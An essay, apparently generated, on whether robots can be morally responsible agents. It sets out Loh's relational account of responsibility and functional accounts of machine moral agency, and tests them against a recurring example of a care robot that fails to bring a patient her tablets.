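# Robots as Morally Responsible Agents, and the Part Played by Trust and Reliability

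## What moral responsibility asks of an agent

To be morally responsible for an action is to be answerable for it in a way that can make praise or blame fitting. Philosophers have mostly discussed moral responsibility with adult human beings in mind, but writers in robot ethics, a fairly young branch of applied ethics, also ask whether a machine could have it. The philosopher Janina Loh, in *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019), dates the adjective "responsible" to thirteenth-century France and finds no systematic use of the term before the nineteenth century. According to Loh, the term became useful once so many people and procedures stood between an action and its result that people could no longer use the older vocabulary of duty and guilt to settle who had to answer for what. Robots came to be considered as possible bearers of responsibility during the twentieth century.

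Much of the disagreement over responsible robots is about what any agent needs to be responsible. Loh's requirements include rationality and the ability to communicate, as one would expect, but also promise, trust and reliability, which philosophers more often treat as separate topics. If these three are needed, a responsible robot would have to be able to do more than reason well and act on its own.

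In a hypothetical case, a robot in a nursing home tells a patient at seven in the evening that it will bring her tablets at eight. A nurse offers to fetch them straight away, but the patient tells her not to bother, since the robot is coming. The robot does not come, and the patient misses her dose. Is the robot responsible for the missed dose in the way the nurse would be if she had said the same thing and not turned up?

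### Robots, agents and patients

Under Loh's definition, a machine must meet six conditions to count as a robot. It must be an electro-mechanical machine with its own body, and have at least one processor, sensors that collect information about the world, and effectors that turn signals into movement. It must also behave autonomously, or at least appear to, and be able to influence its surroundings. This definition excludes many things that people call robots, including ordinary computers, chatbots, drones, and the DaVinci surgical system. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, also requires a physical machine that senses and exerts force, but he requires less autonomy and counts industrial arms that only follow a script.

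The care robot meets both definitions. A program that displayed the same message about the tablets on a bedside screen would not meet Loh's, though it is not obvious why that should affect its responsibility. Loh reports one reason, from roboticists who model their machines on child development. They think that responsible agency requires experience and a sense for particular situations, which an artificial system can get only if it has a body.

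Müller points out that care robots are care robots only in a behavioural sense, meaning that they perform tasks in places where people receive care. The name does not imply that the machines themselves care.

A moral agent is a being whose actions others can judge morally right or wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally. For Müller, agents have responsibilities and patients have rights, because harm to patients matters. A simple animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices is a moral patient but not a moral agent. In 2019, Loh thought existing robots were candidates for moral patients but not for moral agents.

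"Moral agent" is the less precise term, because writers use it in stronger and weaker senses. Some borrow "agent" from software engineering, and Müller notes that this use raises no questions of responsibility or rights. Catrin Misselhorn, whose definition of a robot Loh extends, takes an intermediate position. In *Roboterethik*, she holds that autonomous machines are morally relevant agents in a limited sense and that people can delegate decisions to them, but that they bear no moral responsibility because they lack free will, causality, intention and knowledge. (By causality she presumably means being the real origin of what happens, since a robot can cause things.) So someone who calls the care robot a moral agent has not yet claimed that it is responsible for the missed dose, which would need a separate argument.

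### Causing something and answering for it

Loh regards it as a metaphor to say that the sun is responsible for melting candle wax. The sun caused the melting, but nobody can ask it to explain itself. *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* (Loh 2017), a German article on the same subject, uses the example of rain and a wet street. When someone is responsible for another person's death, however, others expect her to explain what she did and to accept her guilt. The causal use is arguably a second, weaker meaning of the word rather than a metaphor, but the difference matters little here.

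In the 2019 article, Loh draws a minimal definition of responsibility from the history of the term. To be responsible is to be able to answer for something. Calling someone responsible is a normative claim, not just a statement about causes. It also presupposes that the responsible party is an autonomous person with judgement and the ability to reflect.

A technician who concludes that the robot was responsible for the missed dose may mean only that the fault was in the robot and not in the pharmacy's computer. This is a causal claim, and in this story it is true. The patient who says the same words because she feels let down is making a moral claim, which is the kind philosophers argue about.

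Her claim can mean several things. An action is *attributable* to an agent if it shows what the agent is like or cares about. An agent is *answerable* for the action if others can fairly demand that it explain and justify what it did. It is *accountable* if others can fairly respond by, for example, resenting or penalizing it. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, follow the philosopher Gary Watson in distinguishing attributability from accountability, and they treat answerability as the same thing as accountability. David Shoemaker and others keep all three separate, which seems wise for robots. If asked, the care robot might produce a log recording that the lift was out of order. The log would explain the failure, but to justify it the robot would have to offer the broken lift as a reason why not coming was all right, or at least forgivable.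 A robot that could do this might still be answerable but not accountable, if nobody could sensibly resent or punish it.

Loh's account is chiefly about answerability.

### The five elements of a responsibility claim

On Loh's view, the sentence "She is responsible" is incomplete. A full claim has five elements: somebody is responsible *for* something, *to* somebody who may demand an answer, *towards* somebody affected by the matter, and *under* certain norms. Loh's usual example is the theft of a book, and the missed tablets fit the same scheme.

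| Element | Question | The stolen book | The missed tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who is responsible? | The thief | The robot, if it qualifies; if not, people who built it, run it or put it to work |
| Object | For what? | The theft | Not bringing the tablets at eight after saying that it would |
| Authority | To whom? | The judge | The patient herself, or the head of the nursing home |
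| Addressee | Towards whom? | The book's owner | The patient |
| Normative criteria | By what norms? | The criminal code | That one does what one has told others one will do; the home's rules on medicines |

Loh argues that every object of responsibility comes down to actions and their consequences, and that it lies either in the future or in the past. The tablets involve both. Between seven and eight o'clock somebody has the job of seeing that they arrive, and after eight somebody has to answer for their not arriving. Giving a robot the job is easy, and in everyday talk the robot is then "responsible for the evening round", but it does not follow that it can answer for the failure afterwards.

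Loh thinks the authority and the addressee should be kept separate, although many theorists merge them or drop the addressee as superfluous. The nursing home example shows how they differ. The authority needs the same capacities as the subject because it has to follow and judge an explanation, but the addressee needs none of them. Suppose the patient has severe dementia and by half past eight has forgotten about the tablets. She can no longer demand an answer, so her daughter or the head of the home has to demand one for her, but she is still the reason anyone owes it.

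The kind of responsibility depends on which norms are applied. Loh, following the philosopher Kurt Bayertz, calls responsibility "parasitic" because its norms come from elsewhere. Under product liability law, the question about the tablets might be whether a part was defective. Under the home's own rules, it might be whether a member of staff should have checked the round. Whether the robot has wronged the patient matters only under a moral norm, such as doing what one has said one will do, so that question can remain open even after the legal one is fully settled.

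Some accounts of responsibility have more or fewer than five elements. Alfred Schütz, whom Loh credits as the first to treat responsibility explicitly as a relation, had only object and authority, and later writers list as many as seven. For robots, the exact number matters less than the fact that the subject, the one who is responsible, is much harder to identify than the other elements. It is easy to say what went wrong with the tablets, whom it affected, who may complain and by what standard.

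Loh faces the same difficulty with self-driving cars and treats only human beings as subjects of responsibility. Drivers, owners, programmers and sellers, among others, form what Christian Neuhäuser calls a "responsibility network", and each is responsible to the extent that he or she has the necessary capacities. The car can be an object of responsibility in this network and perhaps an addressee. By the same reasoning, the care robot is not a subject, and the designers, the managers of the home and possibly the nurse who let herself be sent away share the responsibility. Loh excludes the car because it lacks the necessary capacities, so this reason would not apply to a machine that had them.

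### Three groups of capacities

The ability to communicate comes first on Loh's list because taking responsibility is an act of communication. An agent that cannot understand and reply to the question "why didn't you come?" cannot answer for anything. Older German writers such as Wilhelm Weischedel required speech. Loh's 2017 article broadens the requirement to communication, since a person who can neither hear nor speak may be fully able to account for herself.

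Autonomy, the next group, has four parts:

- knowledge, meaning awareness of the consequences of what one does;
- awareness of the context, which Loh calls historicity;
- personhood, meaning that the individual figures as a unity;
- a scope of influence, so that what one does makes a difference.

The nurse easily meets all these conditions. She knows what a missed dose can do and that this patient has already sent someone else away. She is the same person at eight who spoke at seven, and she can get to the medicine cupboard. The condition about personhood is harder to apply to the robot. If the home has four machines of the same model under one central program, it is unclear whether the patient was told "I will come" by the machine at her bedside or by the program, which might have sent a different machine at eight.

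Most writers on responsibility would add free will as a separate condition, and Loh acknowledges that leaving it out is close to a minority position. In the 2017 article, freedom appears, if at all, as something the ability to act already presupposes.

Judgement is the capacity to weigh reasons in a particular situation. Loh holds that responsibility requires it because answering for an action is more than responding to a stimulus or a question. The agent must have norms, see how they apply to the case, and measure its conduct against them. Loh cites Kant's distinction between bringing a particular case under a known rule and finding a new rule when no known one applies. If the doctor changes a prescription at half past seven, a nurse with judgement does not bring the old tablets at eight, even if she said at seven that she would, but goes and explains why. Loh divides judgement into a cognitive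 part, which includes reflection and rationality, and an interpersonal part, which includes promise, trust and reliability.

More familiar accounts of responsibility usually require control and knowledge, a pair of conditions that goes back to Aristotle's treatment of force and ignorance as excuses. The nurse had no control over whether she came if somebody locked her in the medicine room, and she did not know that it was eight if somebody had put the clock back. Loh's list covers both excuses under autonomy, with scope of influence serving as the control condition. Misselhorn's reasons for denying responsibility to machines are also mostly of this familiar kind.

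Control and knowledge are primarily conditions for being responsible for a particular action, and a normal adult can lack either on a given occasion. Loh's capacities are standing features of an agent that determine whether it can be responsible for anything at all. A robot could have full control of its wheels and an accurate clock and still lack these capacities.

Even so, Loh's list adds less to the usual pair than its length suggests. Many philosophers already include judgement in control, holding that an agent controls an action only if it could recognise a good reason to act otherwise and act on that reason. Williams (2017) observes in *Verantwortung, Rationalität und Urteil* that many works on responsibility give rationality a special rank. Only the interpersonal half of judgement has no obvious counterpart in the usual pair.

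Loh has also doubted whether to begin with a list of capacities. Coeckelbergh and Loh call the reliance on properties the fundamental problem of the traditional concept, because it leaves people unable to assign responsibility when no candidate has all the required properties. They draw on Emmanuel Levinas, for whom responsibility starts from another being's appeal to me, and propose starting from the one who is owed a response. In the nursing home, this rightly puts the patient first. It also means that anyone asking who is responsible should respond to her at once and spend less time looking for someone to blame. But it does not settle whether the robot is responsible, and Coeckelbergh and Loh say they are not sure machines can be called responsible in any sense they discuss. Deciding whether the robot is responsible still requires something like a list of the capacities it would need.

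### Why promise, trust and reliability?

Judgement, promising, trust and reliability seem at first to be a strange group of capacities. Judgement happens in an agent's thinking, promising is a social practice, and trust is an attitude that one party takes to another. Reliability, meaning consistent performance as expected under stated conditions, is a property that even a kettle can have. Loh calls them "interpersonal institutions", which if anything makes it odder to list them as capacities.

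*Responsibility and Robot Ethics* offers the list without an argument for this part of it, but the 2017 article gives one in a few sentences that rely on the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin. Slightly expanded, the argument is that when an agent judges, it arrives at reasons for acting and commits itself to them. These commitments give its conduct a structure that lets other people perceive it as one agent persisting through time. They also establish what Loh calls a normal case (*Normalfall*), from which promise, trust and reliability follow in social practice.

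The nurse in the earlier example holds that patients should get their medicine on time, and she acts on this every day, even when she is tired. Her patients come to expect it, and her record gives them reason to believe her when she says "I'll be there at eight". If her reasons on one day had no bearing on what she did the next, nobody could rely on her, and it would be unclear what a promise from her meant. Nor could she really answer for anything she had done, because she would no longer stand by the reasons she gave for it.

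This is a decent argument for a connection, but Loh needs more. It shows at most that judgement makes promise, trust and reliability possible, not that they are part of judgement, just as eyesight makes reading possible but reading is not part of eyesight. Loh also writes that commitment to norms guarantees the three, which is too strong. A swindler can commit himself steadily to reasons and plan for years, yet nobody should trust him with money. The argument also involves some double counting, because Loh says the same commitment to norms secures personhood, which is listed under autonomy. A robot that could not commit itself to reasons would therefore fail in two groups for the same defect.

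Coeckelbergh and Loh cite three works to support their claim about the interpersonal part of judgement: an essay by Robert Bernasconi, Paul Ricœur's *Oneself as Another*, and a 2014 book by Janina Sombetzki. Sombetzki's book offers no independent support, because it is Loh's own dissertation, published under Loh's earlier name. For Bernasconi's essay, Coeckelbergh and Loh give a page number but don't explain what it contributes. Ricœur's book does contribute something to the claim.

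Ricœur distinguishes two ways in which a person can stay the same over time. She can keep the same character, much as a thing keeps its properties, or she can keep her word even though her moods and wishes have changed since she gave it. Promising is his model for the second kind of constancy. Others can count on a person who has it, and in his view, because they count on her, she has to answer to them for what she does.

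Ricœur's account is closer to Loh's claim than the argument from Nida-Rümelin, in which promise and trust grow out of judgement. For Ricœur, keeping one's word to someone who is counting on it is part of being responsible. But this links promise and trust directly to responsibility, and doesn't require them to be parts of *judgement*. Loh could accept that with a fairly small change, by making them a fourth group. Being counted on also cannot be sufficient for responsibility, since the patient counted on the robot much as people count on alarm clocks. Ricœur has in mind someone who takes the other's expectation as addressed to her and responds to it, and it is hard to say whether a machine can do that.

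### Three readings of the interpersonal part

Loh's phrase has to be translated into something an agent can do or be, because an institution is not a capacity. There are at least three possible translations, and Loh does not choose between them.

*Trusting well.* On this reading, the agent must be good at deciding whom and what to rely on. The care robot exercises something like this skill, or fails to, when the patient says she has already had her tablets, or when the pharmacy's computer shows that they are on the trolley. This reading fits the word "judgement" best, because deciding what to rely on involves weighing reasons in a particular situation. It is also somewhat plausible as a condition of responsibility, since a small child who believes whatever anyone tells her is not much to blame for where it leads. But a gullible adult usually is at least partly responsible, so the condition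 can only be that the agent can tell good sources from bad, even if it doesn't always use that ability well.

Many readers will take Loh's words "trust and reliability" to mean that a responsible agent must be worthy of trust. This reading is tenable only if it requires the agent to be *capable* of being trustworthy, whether or not it actually is. Trust here means reliance with a further attitude, one that makes it fitting to feel betrayed and not just disappointed when the agent fails. Theories differ over what qualities make an agent a proper object of trust. If only trustworthy agents were responsible, a swindler would escape blame because he is a swindler, and a forgetful nurse would become less answerable with every dose she missed. The swindler is capable of being trustworthy, since he could have dealt honestly, but a kettle is not, however reliable it is.

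An agent can bind itself if it can undertake something in a way that entitles another party to expect it, as people do explicitly when they promise. When the care robot said that it would bring the tablets at eight, it may have made a forecast, as a station display does when it announces a train. In that case the forecast was wrong and the patient had bad luck. Or it may have undertaken to come, and then it owed her something. This reading also accommodates the swindler, whom others blame for breaking his word precisely because he can bind himself.

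Of the three, the ability to bind oneself has the best support in Loh's sources. Nida-Rümelin's commitment to reasons and Ricœur's constancy to one's word are both forms of it. But people are responsible for many things that involve no undertaking. Someone who kicks a stranger has broken no promise, and it seems odd that her guilt should depend on whether she can make one. Loh's best reply is probably that the ability to promise matters as a sign of something more basic, the ability to hold oneself to a reason over time. Without that, the kicker could not accept "you shouldn't have done that" as bearing on what she does tomorrow. The reply is reasonable, but it makes promising itself less important than its place on the list suggests.

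The choice of reading matters because a robot could satisfy one and fail another. Engineers might build a care robot that is excellent at spotting unreliable reports from the pharmacy but cannot commit itself to doing anything. They might also build one that visits a patient at eight every evening, and she would be right to rely on it even though it never owed her a visit.

### Learned, and held by degrees

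Loh holds that a potential subject of responsibility has to learn these capacities over several years. Nobody is born able to give an account of herself or to keep her word. Loh also holds that the capacities come in degrees: one person may communicate better than another, be more autonomous in a given situation, or reason more soundly.

Loh infers from this that responsibility also comes in degrees, and that others should assign it in proportion to an agent's capacities. The question about the missed tablets would then not need a yes-or-no answer. A robot with a modest ability to explain itself, a little autonomy and a rudimentary grasp of what it means to be relied on would be a candidate for a modest share of responsibility, alongside the larger shares of the people around it. In 2019 Loh did not think any robot had reached even that level. Machines could learn, but not yet in moral contexts,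 or only in weakly moral ones, and such capacities cannot simply be given to an agent from the start.

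## Functional accounts of robots as moral agents

Many of the capacities on Loh's list sound like features of a mind, and nobody knows how to build a human-like mind into a care robot. Some philosophers have replied that a machine may not need one to be a moral agent. On their functional accounts, a machine qualifies by what it does in morally important situations and how it comes to do it. These philosophers differ a good deal in how much they claim for the machine, and some claim less than the phrase "moral agent" suggests.

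### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004) give the best-known functional account in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They think disagreements about what an agent is arise partly because people describe the same thing at different levels of abstraction without saying so. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables, which are features an observer has chosen to note, each with a range of possible values. When a collector, a mechanic and an economist discuss a car, for example, the collector may note the alarm and the number of past owners, the mechanic the state of the engine, and the economist the running costs. All three descriptions can be true even though they share almost no features. Some levels are still better than others, for instance because they explain more.

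At a suitable level, an agent is a system that meets three criteria:

- *Interactivity*: the system and its surroundings can act on each other. The care robot stops when somebody steps into the corridor.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without a direct stimulus from outside. At ten to eight, the robot's own clock sends it to the medicine trolley.
- *Adaptability*: what happens to the system can change the rules by which it changes state. After waiting for a busy lift on several evenings, the robot starts to leave earlier.

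Whether a system counts as adaptive can depend on the observer. Floridi and Sanders give the example of Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move, and the coloured beads in each box represent the possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random. After a defeat he removes a bead for each move Menace made, after a draw he doubles those beads, and after a win he quadruples them, so that after enough games Menace no longer loses.

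Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees it respond and make its own moves, but doesn't see it learn. Over a tournament its play improves, so at that level Menace adapts and is an agent. Someone who looks into the boxes sees only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace doesn't adapt and is not an agent.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to argue against calling such machines moral agents. To the patient, the robot seems to make its own decisions, but the designer sees the table of instructions that controls it. If the robot cannot modify the table, it is not a moral agent at the designer's level, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

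Floridi and Sanders can reply that users of commercial software hardly ever see the code, so the user's level is the natural one. This reply is weak if anything important depends on the answer, because a robot does not become more of an agent when its manufacturer keeps the code secret. A better reply is that the nurse's agency would also disappear in a sufficiently detailed description of her brain. If so, a machine can't be disqualified just because its agency disappears under close inspection.

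### Moral agency without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they call an agent a moral agent if it can perform such actions. They imagine two carers in a hospital, H and W. Both record the patients' condition, adjust the room temperature on their own initiative, and revise their procedures according to which treatments worked. H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is a human being and the other a machine, but nobody can tell which is which at this level of abstraction. Anyone who counts the human carer as a moral agent at this level must therefore count the machine as one too.

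Whether a moral agent is good or evil depends on a threshold. Let $o_1, \dots, o_n$ be the observables at the chosen level. The agent is good as long as $f(o_1, \dots, o_n) \le \tau$, where $f$ is the threshold function and $\tau$ is the tolerance. For the care robot, $f$ might be how many minutes late a dose is, and $\tau$ might be thirty. People choose the tolerance by ethical judgement, and the robot need not know about it. A single action over the limit makes an agent evil, which would be a harsh judgement of a nurse who gave one dose forty minutes late.

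Floridi and Sanders expect people to object that machines lack goals, intentional states, freedom and responsibility. They answer that machines can pursue goals, and that moral agency does not require intentional states, which nobody could check for without privileged access to the agent's mind. They also argue that an adaptive machine has all the freedom moral agency requires, because it could have acted differently had it chosen differently.

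Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. But they distinguish identifying the source of a good or evil action from judging whether that source deserves praise or blame. Parents correct children who are too young to be responsible for what they do. A search-and-rescue dog is a source of good when it saves lives, even though the dog is playing a game. Oedipus killed his father despite trying not to, so he was the source of an evil for which he was not responsible.

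Confusingly, Floridi and Sanders call such a source *accountable*, meaning only that the morally important action came from it. Watson and Shoemaker use the word in a much stronger sense. To be responsible as well, the agent would need the right intentional states.

The dog is a better comparison for the care robot than Oedipus, an adult who could have been responsible but has an excuse. The robot needs no excuse if it is the kind of thing that cannot be responsible for anything.

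The position is attractive for practical reasons. Teams write software, managers change the specifications, and the product keeps changing after delivery, so it may be impossible to trace a particular harm to an individual programmer. People can still identify the program as the source and modify, disconnect or delete it. Floridi and Sanders treat these measures as counterparts to the censure of human wrongdoers. However, an engineer could take the same measures against a faulty pump without calling it a moral agent.

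### Sullins and the robot nurse

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this account but adds stricter requirements. He argues that a robot is a moral agent if it meets three conditions at a reasonable level of abstraction. First, it must be significantly autonomous, in the engineering sense that nobody else directly controls it, which rules out remote-controlled robots. Second, its behaviour must be complex enough that people can make sense of it only by ascribing to the robot an intention to do good or harm. Third, making sense of its behaviour must require assuming that the robot has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

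Suppose the care robot finds that the lift is out of order, tells the nurse that the patient has not had her tablets, and asks her to take them up. We would naturally say that the robot believes it is responsible for the dose. Sullins would accept this even if the robot only appears to have that belief, as long as whatever functions as the belief motivates it to deal with moral problems. He thinks a robot that could do a nurse's work in this way would have moral rights as well as responsibilities, though no such robot was available when he wrote.

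These conditions are hard to satisfy because of the word "only". A technician can make sense of the phone call without mentioning duty, because he knows of an instruction to ring the nurse when the route is blocked. Perhaps the program could become so complicated that, in practice, even he would have to talk about its beliefs and duties. But describing something as having a duty can be useful even when it has none, just as people find it useful to say that a chess program wants to protect its queen.

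Sullins also compares robots with guide dogs. People praise the dog as well as its trainer, so praise need not go only to the human behind a technology. He gives two reasons for praising the dog. The more contentious is that the dog has its own wants and well-being, which nobody has shown a robot to have. The less contentious reason is that anything that performs its function well shares in the moral value of the actions it makes possible, but by that standard a white cane deserves praise too.

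### From built-in safety to functional morality

James Moor (2006), a philosopher of computing, sorted machines by how much of the ethical work they do themselves.

| Moor's kind | What puts a machine in it | A care robot of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its use has good or bad consequences for people | Any robot that carries medicines |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers have built safe or decent behaviour into it | A robot whose drawer opens only for the right patient's wristband |
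| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical considerations and works out from them what to do | A robot that weighs a patient's refusal against the harm of a missed dose |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and can justify them, and has the consciousness, intentionality and free will that people normally attribute to adults | None so far |

Moor recommended that engineers try to build explicit ethical agents but left open whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent. A robot can therefore do a lot of moral reasoning and still lack the features people usually think responsibility requires.

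Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), describe a more gradual progression. As *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* reports, they assess machines on two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to values. A hammer has neither, while a machine with *operational* morality has a little of both. Such a machine remains "totally within the control of [the] tool's designers and users", and any decent behaviour it shows is an extension of its designers' values. A machine with *functional* morality can assess and respond to moral challenges itself. Full moral agency, which only human beings have so far, requires a high degree of both autonomy and sensitivity to values.

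Autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations can vary independently, so the stages are less sequential than they sound. An autopilot can fly a plane for hours but responds to very few moral considerations. MedEthEx, an expert system for medical ethics, is sensitive to more of them but only gives advice. Loh counts the autopilot as operational and MedEthEx among the few robots with functional morality, although a program that only gives advice is not a robot under Loh's own definition. Sensitivity seems to count for more than autonomy at this point on the scale, though a care robot working alone on a ward would need both.

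Wallach and Allen discuss driverless trains, which brake when there are people on the track even though the abrupt stop may injure passengers. A human driver in that situation would have to make a moral judgement. Loh reports that Wallach and Allen consider this similarity enough to treat the train as a quasi-agent, but do not claim that it is a moral agent as human beings are. But the engineers had already made the moral judgement when they wrote the program, by weighing the passengers against the people on the track.

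For more capable machines, Wallach and Allen rely on *functional equivalence*. A machine's capacity is functionally equivalent to a human one if it plays the same role in moral life, whether or not it involves the same inner experience. They point out that a computer can represent emotions without having any, and think it may likewise function as if it understood. This commits them only to the weak AI thesis, that machines can simulate mental capacities, and not to the strong thesis, that a machine could really be intelligent, conscious and autonomous as human beings are.

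Understanding that a missed dose is dangerous makes the nurse look for another route, warn somebody, and check on the patient afterwards. Functionalists can ask whether something in the care robot has the same effects, without having to ask whether the robot really understands the danger.

How far a functional account can extend to robots depends on how it describes the function of each capacity. If the function of the nurse's regret is to make her more careful next time, a program that corrects its errors can serve it. If regret also shows the patient that she matters to somebody, a program that produces the right words without any concern for her serves a different function, or serves this one by deceiving her. Wallach and Allen need descriptions that exclude a smoke alarm without requiring a human mind, and it is hard to say what those would be for the capacities that matter most to responsibility.

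### Which kinds of autonomy can a robot have?

Loh applies the idea to autonomy by borrowing four kinds of it from the philosopher Stephen Darwall:

- *personal* autonomy, the ability to form one's own values, goals and ultimate ends;
- *moral* autonomy, the ability to reflect on one's own moral principles;
- *rational* autonomy, which is acting solely on the weightiest reasons;
- *agential* autonomy, which makes a piece of behaviour a genuine action because outside factors do not completely determine it.

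Loh thinks that, for the foreseeable future, robots can have functional equivalents of only rational and agential autonomy. Algorithms may be able to represent reasons and their weights, and a robot can change its internal states without an outside stimulus. Loh finds it hard to imagine equivalents of personal and moral autonomy. A machine would need something that functions like wanting to have certain desires and not others, or like being a source of valid claims on other people.

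This is probably too generous about agential autonomy. Floridi and Sanders also take autonomy to mean changing state without an outside stimulus, but a clock does that when it strikes eight, and nobody would call the striking a genuine action. Loh also suggests that functionally moral systems are those that run mostly on non-determined algorithms, whose output can vary when the input is the same, but a random-number generator is enough to produce that variation.

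Selmer Bringsjord, who denies that robots can ever be moral agents, made a similar point with a robot called PERI. As Sullins describes the experiment, PERI either holds a globe, which represents doing good, or drops it, which represents doing bad. The program determines which it does. If the programmers add a random factor, chance determines it, and PERI still hasn't chosen anything. Sullins answers that culture, education and brain chemistry shape human choices too, so perhaps nobody meets Bringsjord's standard. That is a fair reply to a demand for complete independence from one's programming, but it doesn't support Loh's position, because it gives no reason to think that randomness brings a machine closer to action.

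Loh may be too strict about moral autonomy. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, observes that some existing AI systems can use moral concepts accurately and appropriately. If someone asked such a system what was wrong with a principle it had just applied, and its answer changed how it acted from then on, this process would serve at least part of the function that reflecting on principles serves for a person. A functional account should give the system some credit for that. However, the system might never raise the question unprompted, and it would be doubtful whether its resulting values were its own.

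### Purposes that come from people

Deborah Johnson rejects the functional approach in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She starts from a standard account of action, in which a moral agent's mental states, including an intention to act, cause an outward event that affects somebody. A computer system can produce such an event, but Johnson denies that it can form the intention, which she thinks requires a freedom that machines lack.

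Johnson thinks that computers, unlike stones, are not morally neutral, because designers give them purposes and users add their own. When a machine does something, the designer's, the user's and the machine's intentionality are all present, and the machine's depends on the other two. In her view, this makes the machine a moral entity, a part of what people do to one another, but not a moral agent. If the care robot waits silently beside a broken lift, it does so because somebody decided, or forgot to decide, what it should do when it can't get through.

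One reply to Johnson is that learning machines do things their designers never intended. She can accept this, since the care robot may find its own route to the ward while its purpose of delivering tablets still comes from the nursing home. A bigger problem for her is that people also get many of their purposes from others. Sullins compares programmers with parents, who influence their children's moral decisions without being the only cause of them. Johnson's best answer is probably that a grown child can reject what her parents taught her. But her objection then becomes that a robot cannot revise the purposes people give it. That is a claim about what Darwall calls personal autonomy, which a future machine might conceivably have.

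Whatever purposes a robot is said to have, the people who made it are still responsible for it. According to *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, the designer retains strong moral responsibility even for an agent that can modify its whole table of instructions. Brey (2014) would not call artefacts "agents" at all and would study them as "moral factors" in social and material arrangements. He allows that future robots may be capable of moral deliberation but expects them to lack other important features of human agents. Sven Nyholm speaks of collaborative agency under human supervision.

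### Following rules and acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) object to the idea that a machine could make moral decisions at all. They write about autonomous weapons, but most of what they say would apply to a care robot. One of their arguments is that nobody can codify morality, because no list of rules gives the right answer in every case. A care home might have one rule against waking patients and another against missing doses. A nurse can see which patients she should wake for which tablets, even in unusual cases, without needing a further rule. A machine that can only follow rules would lack this judgement, however many rules it had.

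In their other argument, Purves and his colleagues grant that a machine might always do the right thing. They compare it with a soldier who kills only legitimate targets, but out of racial hatred. He does nothing impermissible, yet it seems better to send someone else. A machine would not have his bad reasons, but they argue that it would not have good ones either, because it does not act for reasons at all.

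The argument from codifiability is the weaker one. Semler points out that it concerns how engineers program machines, and that a machine need not follow a set of moral rules. A system that learns from examples may judge badly, but not because its programmers failed to write a rule for a particular case.

Semler calls the criteria of Floridi and Sanders and of Sullins highly revisionary, and argues that a machine could meet a much stricter standard, which requires acting for reasons. The machine would have to notice what is morally relevant, treat it as a reason for or against acting, and be able to decide differently when the reasons are different. In Semler's example, a man called Aleks can take a quick way home that will injure a bystander or a slower one that will injure nobody. He might notice the bystander and still not treat the injury as a reason against the quick way. Similarly, a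 care robot might record that a patient is in pain without this affecting the order in which it visits patients.

Semler also requires moral understanding, which includes being able to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, put it in one's own words and apply it to similar cases. Suppose a machine believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. Semler holds that it has acted for a moral reason and can deserve praise, even if it is not conscious.

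This answers Purves and his colleagues only if having states that work like beliefs and desires is enough for acting on a reason, which they would presumably deny. The argument again relies on functional equivalence, though for a far more capable machine than Menace. In Semler's favour, reasons matter partly because they affect how an agent behaves when circumstances change. A nurse who is punctual only because inspectors are in the building will be late once they leave. A robot that responds to the patients' needs would be punctual whether or not inspectors were there, and engineers could test this by varying the conditions. But people would object to the nurse's motive even if the inspectors never left, and testing for punctuality doesn't address that objection.

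### Acting wrongly and answering for it

Semler defines a moral agent, roughly, as one that can both act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders deliberately leave responsibility out of their definition. They could say that the care robot did something morally bad at eight o'clock simply because the dose went over the threshold. On Semler's account, the robot did wrong only if it had an obligation, which would require it to be able to take the patient's need as a reason. Two people could therefore agree about everything the robot did and still disagree about whether it acted wrongly.

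Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, asks how people can challenge machines that purportedly make moral decisions, and largely leaves the robot's status aside. Aijaz has in mind explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense and does not think full ethical agents are imminent. The paper gives five grounds for a challenge: the decision may conflict with a valid ethical theory or an accepted standard, the machine may have had false or incomplete information, it may be unable to explain itself, its decision may have worked out badly in practice, or people may have had no way to evaluate and override it. The patient's daughter could use several of these, for example by complaining that the robot had no information about the lift or that the staff could not redirect it.

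She could make these complaints without calling the robot responsible. Aijaz provides a timeline to help developers anticipate challenges, and it is mainly developers who would have to respond. Aijaz treats the power to intervene and override as the most important of the five, and holds that human decisions must take precedence. This is sensible for a care robot, but it gives the robot a lower standing than the nurse, who may have to defer to a doctor but can object and ask him to justify himself.

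The functional accounts make a good case that some kinds of agency do not require a human-like mind. A robot can respond to a situation, act without anyone's direct control, learn, and harm somebody in a way that no human intended or foresaw. These abilities are much weaker evidence that it can answer for the harm. Müller thinks an AI system would need far more serious moral autonomy than people currently attribute to such systems before it could explain its reasoning.

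Suppose the care robot told the patient that the lift had broken down, that it should have rung the nurse, and that it would do so in future, and then did. It would have given her much of what she could expect from a nurse who had let her down. That might be enough if she only wanted to know what had happened and to get her tablets on time. But she might also want the robot to acknowledge that it had wronged her, and it is not clear that a functional equivalent of an acknowledgement would count as one.

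## Whether a responsible agent must be conscious

People who doubt that a robot could really acknowledge a wrong often do so because they assume it feels nothing, whereas a nurse who apologises for a missed dose normally feels bad about it. In philosophers' terms, they think the robot lacks *phenomenal consciousness*. A being has this if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to have a headache. *Sentience*, in the narrower sense that many writers use, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

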